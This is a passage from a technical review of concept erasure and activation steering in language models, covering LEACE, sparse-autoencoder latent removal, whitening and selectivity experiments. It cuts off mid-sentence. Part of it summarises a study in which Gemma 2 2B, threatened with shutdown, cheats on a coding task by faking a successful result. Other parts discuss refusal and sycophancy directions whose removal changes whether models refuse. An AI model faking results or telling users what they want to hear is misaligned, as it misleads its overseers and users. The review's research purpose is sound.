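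The limit above assumes perfect erasure. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that methods relying on a trained probe can do much worse. They proved that a probe may use a correlated feature even when the concept's own features allow 100% accuracy. Their proof covers probes trained to keep the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. If a correlated feature also separates those examples, tilting the boundary to use it increases that distance.

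Suppose a probe for a concept c has picked up a task feature m, so that its weights are 0.8 for c and 0.6 for m. Removing the part of the activation along these weights changes the task entry from m to

0.64m − 0.48c

A task classifier that reads only this entry ignored the concept before the removal and depends on it afterwards.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on three real datasets and an artificial one. In one real dataset, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept to remove was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". The other two contained tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. The researchers varied how often the task and concept labels agreed, from 50% of examples (no relation) upwards.

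They first trained a "clean" task classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help it predict the label. Removing the concept should not have changed its accuracy. But on the contradiction task, INLP reduced its accuracy to chance at every level of agreement above 50%. On the tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

Stopping the removal early didn't solve the problem. The artificial task was to detect number words, and the concept was sentence length. With 80% agreement, by the time accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. Anyone who took a drop in accuracy after INLP as evidence that a model uses a concept would therefore have been wrong about these classifiers.

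Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains a network to do the task while making a probe for the concept fail. This reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation words, and made no significant difference on the other datasets.

### What LEACE's guarantee does and doesn't fix

LEACE addresses part of this criticism. It is computed from covariances rather than from the boundary a probe learns, and it removes all linear information about the concept in one step, so no later rounds can destroy other features. If the task feature is uncorrelated with the concept and its direction is perpendicular to the concept's, LEACE does not change it.

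However, LEACE also fails the clean-classifier test when the concept and the task are correlated. In the example with anger and politeness, a classifier that used only politeness would receive B + 0.5A after the edit, so it would start to depend on anger.

A second problem is that training a new classifier on the edited activations can undo much of the reduction in bias. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. The accuracy of profession prediction fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

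LEACE can also make a model seem to depend on a concept more than it does. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from the input to every layer of several language models. In a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. They concluded that the models rely heavily on parts of speech. But parts of speech correlate with many other properties that help to predict the next word, and erasure weakens those too. Removing random dimensions doesn't control for this. A better control would erase another property that correlates with the same features and is just as easy to read from the model's representations.

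### An erasure test on chest X-rays

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured these effects on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They trained a model to detect a collapsed lung and erased the concept of a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The published counts give a correlation of about 0.54 between the two, so after perfect erasure a linear probe could explain at most 71% of the variance in the diagnosis.

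Accuracy here is the chance that a random image with a collapsed lung scores higher than a random image without one, where 0.5 is guessing. LEACE reduced this from 0.907 to 0.731 for a linear probe, but only from 0.918 to 0.897 for a small neural network. The linear probe also became much worse at detecting collapsed lungs with a tube than those without. One would expect this if erasure subtracts part of the concept from its correlate, because a tube then lowers the score for a collapsed lung.

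Chest tubes were still detectable after erasure. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker who knew the diagnosis ranked an image with a tube above one without it 77% of the time, compared with 87% before erasure. A linear attacker did so 61% of the time. He and colleagues proved that some linear information must remain within these groups. The overall covariance is the covariance within groups plus the covariance of the group averages. LEACE makes this total zero, so if the average activation still differs between diagnoses, the covariance within groups must cancel the covariance of the averages.

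An alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the covariance within each diagnosis group. It raised the linear probe's accuracy to 0.865, with almost the same leakage within groups as LEACE. However, a linear probe can again infer tubes from the diagnosis. This makes sense if the recipient of the data is allowed to know the diagnosis anyway, but not if the goal is to hide tubes altogether.

These results come from one strongly correlated pair, and only about 34 images in each test set showed a tube without a collapsed lung. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, most of them weakly correlated. On those pairs, TC-LEACE's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Non-linear attackers remained a much larger problem. After LEACE, small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90 on new photographs, compared with only 0.54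 to 0.55 for linear attackers.

Another newer eraser, SPLINCE, is meant to protect the task by preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label while erasing the concept (*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, 2026). This doesn't get around the limit of 1 − ρ², because an edit can preserve a covariance by magnifying what remains. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that linear probes retrained after SPLINCE and after LEACE differed by at most 0.009.

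### Removing a spurious correlation with latents

Another way to remove a concept is to set its latents in a sparse autoencoder to zero. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included a test of this in their benchmark suite, *SAEBench*. They train a linear probe on biased data in which, for instance, profession and gender are correlated, so the probe learns both. They then set the latents most closely associated with gender to zero and check how well the same probe predicts profession on balanced data. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines the score as the share of the lost accuracy that the removal recovers. If the bias had reduced accuracy from 90% to 60% and removing the latents raised it to 75%, the score would be 0.5.

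Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 autoencoders, mainly by removing 20 latents at a time. On Gemma 2 2B, matryoshka autoencoders did best and generally improved with larger dictionaries, while most other types got worse. The researchers suggest that larger dictionaries split gender across more latents, so removing a fixed number leaves more gender information behind. However, matryoshka autoencoders had no such advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160m.

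*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later cast doubt on the test. Using artificial data with known features, Chanin compared 35 trained autoencoders with a perfect dictionary built from the true directions. With ten latents removed, 11 of the 35 scored higher than the perfect dictionary. With 500 removed, better dictionaries tended to score worse (rank correlation −0.64). On Gemma, scores for two of four autoencoders fell as training continued, even with only ten latents removed.

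A likely reason is that a perfect dictionary has only one latent for the unwanted concept, so removing ten latents also removes nine for other concepts, some of which may help with the task. A dictionary that spreads the unwanted concept over ten latents would lose less. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the test, so SAEBench's ranking of autoencoder types is weak evidence about which type best separates correlated concepts.

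### Does a model need the direction that a probe found?

Two small forum studies from 2026 removed probe directions from language models to see whether the models' behaviour depended on them. One tested directions for refusal (declining a request) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The experimenter removed the component along each direction at every token and measured how often the corresponding behaviour still occurred.

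| Model and behaviour | Removing the difference of means | Removing the weights of a fitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, refusal | Reduced it | Reduced it |
| Gemma 2, refusal | Raised it by 3 points | Reduced it |
| Llama 3, sycophancy | Reduced it | No clear effect |
| Mistral 7B, refusal | Did not reduce it | Failed at three of four checkpoints |

According to the post, steering along the directions changed the behaviour in every case, even where removal failed. A correlate in the direction can explain this. Suppose the difference of means is d₁ + 2d₂, where d₁ is the direction the model uses, d₂ belongs to a correlate, and the two are perpendicular and equal in length. Adding this vector raises the intended feature by its full amount. But removing the component along it leaves 80% of the intended feature, because most of the vector points along d₂.

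In Gemma, the experimenter first removed the main direction in which activations varied within the two groups, then recomputed the difference of means. Removing this corrected vector lowered refusals by 17 points. The post proposes using the cosine between the original and corrected vectors to choose which one to remove. This rule worked in all 22 test cases, but the experimenter had chosen its cutoff using the same cases. In Mistral, the difference of means detected refusals no better than chance, so it isn't surprising that removing it didn't reduce them.

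The other study gave Gemma 2 2B a coding task that it had supposedly failed seven times, under threat of shutdown if it failed again. The model could cheat by faking a successful result. The experimenter trained two probes on activations from the replies, one for cheating and one for how the model engaged with the task, then subtracted their directions at every token while the model wrote new replies.

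This did not reliably reduce cheating. Across six tests, with 30 to 50 replies per condition, the average change was about zero according to one AI judge and −9 percentage points according to another. Most of the second figure came from a single test with a 30-point drop, which the other judge's ratings did not confirm. The uncertainty in each test was about 20 to 25 points, so the results rule out a large, consistent effect but not a moderate one. The two judges agreed only moderately on which replies cheated. The forum automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing.

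One possible explanation is that the cheating probe detected the text of a cheating reply rather than the decision to cheat. The probe would easily recognise activations from a reply that already describes a fake result, but removing the direction it uses would not necessarily stop the model from faking another result. Later layers might also rebuild the removed information from other tokens, and removal would then fail even if the model normally used the direction.

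## When one feature is steered, which others move?

Steering overrides the way features usually occur together. Low barometer readings are correlated with rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't make it rain. Likewise, adding a pure anger vector while a model writes a polite letter may make the letter both angry and polite, a combination that was rare in training. A correlation in the data therefore isn't enough to predict that steering one feature will move the other.

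Even so, steering one concept often changes others. Researchers call these changes off-target effects, and they can arise in four main ways.

### Four routes to an off-target effect

The steering vector may also contain a feature correlated with the target. As the section on probes explained, an anger vector computed as a difference of means over ordinary letters also lowers politeness. The correlation in the data causes this side effect, but only because the researcher computed the vector from examples in which anger and politeness were correlated.

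Feature directions may also overlap. Suppose the steering vector is exactly the anger direction, which has a cosine of −0.3 with the politeness direction. A probe along the politeness direction then falls by 0.3 for each unit of anger added. Whether the output becomes less polite depends on how later layers read politeness. If their weights are at right angles to the anger direction, the probe score falls even though the politeness they read hasn't changed. If they read along the politeness direction itself, adding anger has the same effect on them as removing politeness.

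Even a pure vector with no overlap can have side effects, because later layers may compute one concept from another. Angry writers are less polite on average, so a network trained to predict text may learn to lower its politeness feature when its anger feature is high. This would turn the correlation in the data into a causal link inside the network. The link would probably be weaker in a letter full of courteous phrases, because those phrases are direct evidence of politeness.

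Finally, normalisation rescales every feature. Adding a steering vector half as long as the activation and at right angles to it shrinks unrelated features by about 11% when the next block normalises the result.

| Route | Test | Result that points to this route |
|---|---|---|
| The vector contains the correlate | Rebuild the vector from examples balanced for the other concept | The side effect disappears |
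| The directions overlap | Steer with the balanced vector and score the other concept at the same layer | The score changes at once |
| Later layers compute one concept from the other | Score the other concept at every later layer | The score is unchanged at the steered layer but changes afterwards |
| Normalisation | Steer once with the vector and once with its negative | Other features shrink towards zero both times |

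Reversing a small steering vector roughly reverses the first three effects but not the shrinkage. Subtracting the negative vector's effect from the positive vector's and halving the result therefore cancels most of the shrinkage.

### Scales between opposites

In the 1950s, psychologists began asking people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as soft–hard or kind–cruel. Ratings on dozens of scales followed about three underlying dimensions, which correspond to how good, strong and active something is. For example, words rated as soft also tend to be rated as kind.

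In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) tested whether language models have the same structure and whether it predicts off-target effects. They used a survey of 1,750 Americans in which about 24 people rated each word on each scale, and kept 301 words and 28 scales. For the models, they used token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. To get a vector for each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, subtracted one word's embedding from the other's, rescaled each difference to length 1 and averaged the results. A word's score on a scale was the cosine between its embedding and the scale's vector.

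The scores correlated moderately with people's ratings (0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale). Kozlowski and colleagues then asked whether the scales were related to each other in the same way as in the survey. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B.

| Measure of how two scales are related in the model | Match with their correlation in the survey |
|---|---|
| Correlation of scores over the 301 survey words | 0.82 |
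| Correlation of scores over the whole vocabulary | 0.73 |
| Cosine between the two scale vectors | 0.76 |

The last row matters most for steering. Many of the cosines were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3, far larger than we would expect between random directions in a space with this many dimensions.

These cosines could come from the word pairs used to build the vectors, even if the model's own directions for softness and kindness don't overlap. "Kind" and "cruel" also differ in how pleasant they are, and so do many soft and hard words. Suppose the model had perpendicular directions of length 1 for softness, kindness and pleasantness. If the soft–hard vector were softness plus 0.4 times pleasantness, and the kind–cruel vector were kindness plus 0.8 times pleasantness, their cosine would be 0.23.

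To test steering, Kozlowski and colleagues asked the models which of two opposites they associated more with a word. They rescaled the probabilities of the two answers to add to 1, then averaged over ten pairs of opposites and both orders of presentation. They then moved the word's embedding along one scale vector by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked about all the other scales. In their illustration, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" makes the model more likely to call winter kind.

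The off-target effects grew with the cosine between the two scale vectors. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. They were smaller but still clear in the 12B and 27B models. Llama and Qwen models showed similar, somewhat weaker patterns.

The edit happens before the first layer, so later layers may infer kindness from beauty, as people seem to. Because the cosines closely match the human correlations, this inference and the overlap between vectors both predict larger effects for the same pairs of scales. Removing the part of the "beautiful" vector that lies along the "kind" vector, then steering again, could separate the two explanations. Any remaining off-target effect would have to come from something other than the measured overlap.

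### The same test in the middle layers

Researchers usually steer activations in the middle of a network. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) therefore repeats the study at layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, with 360 words and 32 scales. It represents each word by its average activation over four short prompts about the word, such as a request to define it.

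The scales again shared a few dimensions. The top three dimensions explained more than 45% of the variance in the 32 vectors in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one. If the vectors had all been perpendicular, any three dimensions could have explained only 9%.

For the steering test, the researchers added a vector a third as long as the activation, only at the tokens of the word in question. The model gives its answer at a later token, so the vector couldn't directly raise the probability of an answer word. They steered in both directions and subtracted one result from the other, which cancels most of the effect of normalisation. The off-target effects still followed the cosines in sign and size.

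The off-target effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but the intended effects were also about ten times smaller. Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the larger model mainly responds less to this kind of steering, so the smaller off-target effects don't necessarily mean that larger models keep concepts more separate. To compare models, one should therefore divide the off-target effect by the intended one.

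Percentage points can also understate a steering effect when a model is already confident. Adding 1 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 99% only to 99.6%. Many off-target effects in Qwen3 1.7B appeared to be near zero for this reason, and the cluster at zero disappeared when Kozlowski and Boutyline measured changes in log-odds.

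### A geometry designed to avoid side effects

If overlapping directions cause side effects, a different way of measuring angles might reveal vectors that avoid them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed one for a model's last step. As described earlier, the model there compares the final activation λ with an unembedding vector γ for every token. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are

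λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

A concept W, such as male-to-female, has a direction γ_W, estimated as the shared direction of the vector differences between paired words like king–queen and actor–actress. Adding a vector v to the activation changes the log-odds for W in proportion to v·γ_W and the log-odds for another concept Z in proportion to v·γ_Z. A vector that steers W without affecting Z must therefore be at right angles to γ_Z.

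Park and colleagues require this only for "causally separable" concepts, which can take any combination of values. Gender and English-to-French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be translated into both languages at once.

One can't simply use γ_W as the steering vector, because the model's predictions don't determine the angles between unembedding vectors. Suppose the vectors for two concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Replace every unembedding vector (a, b) with (a + b, b) and every activation (p, q) with (p, q − p). All dot products stay the same, since

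p(a + b) + (q − p)b = pa + qb

so every prediction stays the same too. Yet the two concept vectors are now (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71. Steering with (1, 0) now moves both concepts, while (1, −1) moves only the first.

To find such vectors, Park and colleagues also assume that if a token is drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its strength on one separable concept is independent of its strength on another. For example, one can infer little from the fact that a word is French about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The proof requires only that the two strengths be uncorrelated. Because every token counts equally, however often it appears in text, the assumption can hold even if French texts are mostly about men.

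The rest follows from the covariance formula in the first section. Put the vectors of as many separable concepts as there are dimensions into the columns of a matrix G, and write each token's unembedding vector as a constant plus Gc, where c lists its strengths on those concepts. Then

Cov(γ) = G Cov(c) Gᵀ

and, if G can be inverted,

Gᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ G = Cov(c)⁻¹

If the strengths are uncorrelated, Cov(c) has zeros everywhere off the diagonal, and so does its inverse. For any two of these concepts, therefore,

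γ_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ_Z = 0

The left side is the "causal inner product", which replaces the ordinary dot product for measuring angles. It also gives the steering vector, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, whose ordinary dot product with γ_Z is zero. In the example, where the strengths are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the formula gives (1, −1), as it should. Using the causal inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, as described earlier, and then taking ordinary dot products.

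### How well the causal inner product works

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, mostly grammatical changes such as singular to plural, in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs were nearly at right angles under the causal inner product. Most separable pairs were also nearly at right angles under the ordinary inner product, which the researchers think may be a side effect of training. But the vector from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts until the researchers whitened the space. In Gemma 2B, angles under the ordinary inner product didn't reflect the concepts' meanings, but angles under the causal inner product still did.

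They then steered the final activations of unfinished sentences whose most likely next word was "king", such as "Long live the". The male-to-female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but left the log-odds of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. With enough steering, "queen" became the most likely next word after "Long live the".

This is good evidence that the vectors for these word pairs can be separated at the output. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary steering, because no layers follow the edit that could compute one concept from another. The change in log-odds is a dot product between known vectors, so the test mainly repeats the measurement of their angles. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the middle layers. It also doesn't directly cover concepts such as sycophancy, where no two single words differ only in that concept.

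Some concepts that aren't separable still had large inner products after whitening, mainly within groups such as verb forms and languages. This doesn't necessarily show that whitening preserves relations of meaning, because the overlaps among languages could arise just from two vectors sharing a language. Suppose whitening only made the average vectors for English, French, German and Spanish perpendicular and equally long. The vectors from English to French and from French to German would have a cosine of −0.5, because French is the end of one and the start of the other. The vectors from English to French and from German to Spanish would be perpendicular. The experiment found this pattern in the sizes of the overlaps.

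### Does whitening remove meaning?

Kozlowski and colleagues argue that the overlaps between their scales are part of what the words mean, so removing the overlaps distorts the concepts. When they whitened the embeddings, the average correlation between the models' scores and people's ratings fell by about 20%. In their view, people use what the scales have in common when they rate a word, and whitening discards it.

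The formula shows how this could happen. Suppose two concepts have strengths of variance 1 and a correlation of ρ across the vocabulary, and the researcher knows both pure directions. After whitening, a word's score on the first is proportional to

c₁ − ρc₂

This is the part of the first strength that the second can't predict. Its correlation with the first strength is √(1 − ρ²), or 0.8 when ρ is 0.6, so a 20% loss is a plausible size for the effect Kozlowski and colleagues describe.

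But whitening also enlarges directions in which the vectors barely vary, which may be mostly noise. With only ten word pairs per scale, the vectors are probably already noisy. A useful control would stretch and shrink the space by the same amounts along random directions. If agreement with people's ratings fell just as much, we couldn't infer anything about shared meaning from the loss.

*Concepts Whisper* (2026) used this type of control to test whether whitening helps align the representations of different languages, in 17 models and four language pairs. The directions that the causal inner product selects gave no measurable improvement over randomised ones with the same amounts of stretching. This weakens the claim that these directions are the natural ones for comparing meanings, though the result doesn't concern steering.

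Another objection is that whitening makes even opposites look unrelated. The critique discussed earlier, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, applied the same method to emotion words. Words for joy should score below zero on an axis for sadness, but after whitening their scores clustered around zero. If a space had at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular, so every made-up category would pass the test. According to the critique, a right angle in a real model is informative only if the cosine is clearly smaller than random vectors would give.

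The assumption about the vocabulary helps explain the result for joy and sadness. Rare features that exclude each other are almost uncorrelated. Joy words and sadness words are both tiny parts of the vocabulary, so whitening puts their directions almost at right angles. Almost any two small groups of words are nearly uncorrelated over the vocabulary, so zero correlation there is a poor test of whether two concepts can vary freely.

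Non-zero cosines after whitening are also hard to interpret, because the same association can appear with either sign depending on how one builds the vectors. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats values near zero as a sign that concepts are approximately separable, and structured deviations as a sign that they remain associated. But when two concepts have correlation ρ, whitening gives their pure directions a cosine of −ρ, whatever the angle between them was before. If the vectors are instead differences of means, which each contain some of the other concept, the cosine is +ρ.

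The two groups mostly measured different things. Park and colleagues looked for vectors that change one concept at the output and leave others alone, and found them for pairs of words. Kozlowski and colleagues measured how well scores predict human ratings, and information shared between concepts can improve those predictions. Whitening could therefore improve steering while making scores less accurate. To test this, one could steer the same model with whitened and unwhitened vectors, adjust their strengths until the intended effects are equal, and compare the off-target effects.

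### Personality traits

Personality traits allow a similar comparison with people, because psychologists have measured how the traits correlate. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) steered models along the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they had a language model write 500 first-person statements expressing the trait and 500 expressing its opposite. The steering vector was the difference between the mean activations on the two sets.

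They then asked open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it saw children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog. They steered 13 models towards and away from each trait at ten strengths, from zero up to the most effective, and scored the answers for all five traits. The steered trait's score usually changed steadily with steering strength. A straight line explained at least 75% of the variance in 96% of cases for the steered trait, compared with 56% of cases for the other traits.

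Blas and colleagues summarised the side effects in a five-by-five table for each model. Each entry is the correlation between the steered trait's score and another trait's score across the ten strengths, averaged over steering towards the trait and away from it. Their "leakage" measure, the average size of the entries for pairs of different traits, was, for example, 0.4 for Qwen3 8B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

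The paper describes leakage as the movement of other traits per unit of steering, but a correlation doesn't measure how far they move. If agreeableness rises from 3 to 5 and openness rises linearly with it from 3.0 to 3.1, their correlation is 1, although openness has barely changed. The slope of openness against agreeableness, 0.05 in this case, would measure the side effect better.

The selection of data also inflates the leakage measure, because Blas and colleagues included only trends for which a straight line explained at least 75% of the variance. Each such trend has a correlation with steering strength of at least about 0.87 in absolute value, so any two of them must have a correlation with each other of at least 0.5 in absolute value. Leakage can be below 0.5 only if the correlations for steering towards and away from a trait partly cancel, or if excluded pairs count as zero. Leakage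 therefore mostly measures how consistently the side effects reverse with the direction of steering.

For the comparison with people, Blas and colleagues used a theory that sorts the five traits into two groups. Conscientious people tend to be agreeable and low in neuroticism, while extraverted people tend to be open to experience. The theory therefore predicts the sign of the correlation for four pairs of traits.

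| Pair of traits | Predicted sign in people | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | Positive | 10 |
| Neuroticism and agreeableness | Negative | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | Positive | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | Negative | 1 |

The models matched the human pattern in 24 of 52 cases, or 46%. Blas and colleagues conclude that the results depart from human psychology and may indicate a gap between human psychology and what the models have learned. But they counted a match only if the sign was right when they steered either trait in either direction, apart from correlations they had to exclude. With random signs, all four signs would be right only 6% of the time, or 25% if reversing the vector always reversed the effect. The overall match is therefore better than chance, although neuroticism and conscientiousness clearly depart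 from the human pattern.

The models may still represent people accurately despite this mismatch, because the human correlations describe which traits occur together across a population, while the experiment measures what happens when one trait is changed. A model could encode the fact that neurotic people tend to be less conscientious, yet its responses might not become less conscientious when someone adds a neuroticism vector. The way the vectors were built could also have contributed to the mismatch, since statements written to sound neurotic may describe someone who worries about details and so sounds conscientious. Rebuilding the neuroticism vector from statements matched for conscientiousness would show how much of the mismatch comes from the examples.

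## Do separate directions give separate control?

Experiments only partly support the idea that steering one concept leaves others unchanged when each has a separate direction. The idea is a natural one because off-target effects tend to grow with the cosine between two steering vectors. Much depends on what "separate" means. It could mean that the vectors are at right angles, or that the directions come from sparse autoencoder latents that each respond to only one concept.

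### Sentences with four known concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar with random choices to generate 382,459 sentences. Each has labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). By changing how often each combination appeared, they could set the correlation between two values, such as science and positive sentiment, anywhere from 0 to 1. They trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and left the models unchanged.

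Their first score measures how well single latents identify the concepts. For each value, such as past tense, they found the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with the label in the training data. They then measured that correlation on test sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated:

mean correlation coefficient = average over concepts of corr(best latent, label)

For a probe, the probe score replaces the latent. A latent that had learned "scientific and positive" would do well on correlated training data and worse on the test sentences.

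Probes scored highest up to a training correlation of 0.9, although their scores were steady only up to about 0.5 and then fell. An autoencoder trained on differences between pairs of activations kept a steady score even at a correlation of 1. Labels alone can't separate two concepts that always occur together, so this result depends on the method's assumption that only a few concepts differ between any two sentences.

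A second set of scores shows how the concepts are spread over the latents. The disentanglement of latent i is

1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

where Pᵢⱼ is concept j's share of the latent's total importance for predicting the concepts, and the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. With four concepts, a latent that helps to predict only one scores 1, one that helps equally with two scores 0.5, and one that helps equally with all four scores 0. Completeness applies the same formula to a single concept and its spread over the latents. Two further scores measure how accurately a classifier can recover the concepts from the latents, and how simple that classifier can be.

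The autoencoders did well on everything except completeness. Most latents predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A probe's accuracy generally levelled off only once it used about ten of these latents. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering a latent might move its own concept too little, but would rarely move the others.

### Steering the best latents

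To test this, they set the best latent for each value to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes at the last layer then measured how the log-odds of every value changed. Write E(a→b) for the change in value b when one steers the latent for value a. The two main scores are

selectivity of a = |E(a→a)| / Σ |E(a→b)|

independence of a = |E(a→a)| / Σ |E(b→a)|

where b runs over all values of the other concepts. Selectivity is high if a latent moves little besides its own concept value, and independence is high if other concepts' latents hardly move that value. Both scores can exceed 1.

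Suppose steering the latent for science raises the log-odds of science by 2. It also changes the log-odds of past and present tense by 0.3 each, active and passive voice by 0.2 each, and the three sentiments by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. A shift in tense counts twice because the past can't become more likely without the present becoming less likely. The side effects add up to 2.2, so selectivity is 2 / 2.2, or 0.91. If all seven unrelated values changed as much as science did, selectivity would be 0.14.

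The table gives the average scores. Top-K autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents active, ReLU autoencoders use a penalty instead, and shift autoencoders are trained on differences.

| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
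| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

At a selectivity of 0.25, the side effects total four times the intended effect. Some latents were much more selective, scoring as high as 1.29, but Mueller and colleagues conclude that most latents don't give selective control even when they look disentangled.

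Correlations in the autoencoder's training data don't seem to be the main cause of the side effects. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased average selectivity in four of the six comparisons and lowered it in two. Feature hedging, which makes a narrow dictionary mix correlated features, should have lowered selectivity more consistently. But the language models never changed, so the experiment doesn't test whether correlations in their own training text cause the side effects.

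One likely reason for the mismatch is that the disentanglement score depends only on a latent's activity, while steering depends on the vector it adds. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports a similar gap. The paper selected latents by a coefficient measuring their association with a task, then steered them. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and had the opposite sign in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

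The low completeness may also reduce selectivity. If a concept is spread over ten latents, steering one of them may produce only a small part of the possible effect but all of that latent's side effects. Choosing latents by their estimated effect on the probe instead of by correlation gave much larger changes but slightly lower selectivity. Steering all the latents for a concept together would show whether their side effects cancel or add up.

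### Why effects can add and still spread

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether latents interact. They call two latents disjoint if the effect of steering both equals the sum of their separate effects:

E(a and b→a) = E(a→a) + E(b→a)

They compared the predicted and actual changes for science and for positive sentiment at five steering strengths. R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder, even at a training correlation of 0.9, where they had expected more interaction.

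A made-up example shows how this fits with low selectivity.

| Latents steered | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +2 | +1 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.5 | +3 |
| Both | +2.5 | +4 |

The effects of the two latents add exactly, yet each latent moves both concepts. In a linear system, the effects of any two vectors add, whatever the angle between them. This holds even for two copies of the same vector, so additivity can't show that two latents act on separate parts of the activation.

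Latents can also be selective without being disjoint. Suppose a later layer has a sarcasm feature that activates only if anger and politeness are both high. Steering either one alone leaves sarcasm at zero, but steering both raises it.

If effects are additive, unselective latents can still give selective control in combination. Based on the table, adding the science latent and subtracting a third of the positive one would raise science by 1.83 and leave sentiment unchanged. This assumes that additivity also holds for negative amounts, which the experiment didn't test. Still, low selectivity for single latents doesn't show that a model can't change the concepts separately.

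If the effects of two steering directions simply add, the order of applying them doesn't matter, even if each direction moves many concepts. Weak dependence on order therefore doesn't show that the directions give separate control. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) takes it as evidence for independent pathways. The paper steered a language model along two directions involved in moral judgements, applying them in both orders at two layers. The order mattered less than it did for random pairs of directions (an average difference of 0.72 instead of 0.92). This could also be due to chance, since about 8% of random pairs depended on the order even less. Removing the directions instead had almost no selective effect.

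### What the probes can and can't show

The near-perfect additivity in Mueller and colleagues' experiment partly follows from where they measured it. They trained the shift autoencoders on the last layer, which the probes also read. A linear probe's response to the sum of two vectors is the sum of its responses to each, so additivity is guaranteed there. They attached the other autoencoders to the middle layer, so later layers could have made their effects interact.

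Even then, the added vector is still in the residual stream at the last layer, so a probe can detect it even if no layer in between has used it. On ordinary sentences, the probes did no better than chance at predicting concepts other than their own, but they might still respond to an unrelated vector five times stronger than usual. Some of the measured side effects could therefore be interference in the probes, with no change in the text the model writes.

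Mueller and colleagues give a few examples of steered text. When they steered Gemma towards science, a story that began "Once upon a time" became one about a girl with congenital heart disease. When they used a latent from an autoencoder trained on data in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the girl was also brave. The steering vector seems to have included positive sentiment as well as science, but a few examples can't show how often this happens.

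The models are also small, the sentences are artificial, and a person might want to control far more than four categorical concepts. The poor selectivity is more striking in such a simple setting, because these concepts should be easy to separate. But the results provide less evidence about how often steering would fail with other concepts or in larger models.

### Right angles at one layer

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether directions at right angles give separate control. Earlier work had suggested that a single direction v, found as a difference of means, controls whether a model refuses a harmful request. Wollschläger and colleagues instead found a direction r by adjusting a vector step by step until adding it made the model refuse and removing it stopped refusals, with as little change as possible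 to other answers. They could also require r to be at right angles to v.

If v has length 1 and r·v = 0, removing v from an activation doesn't change its score along r:
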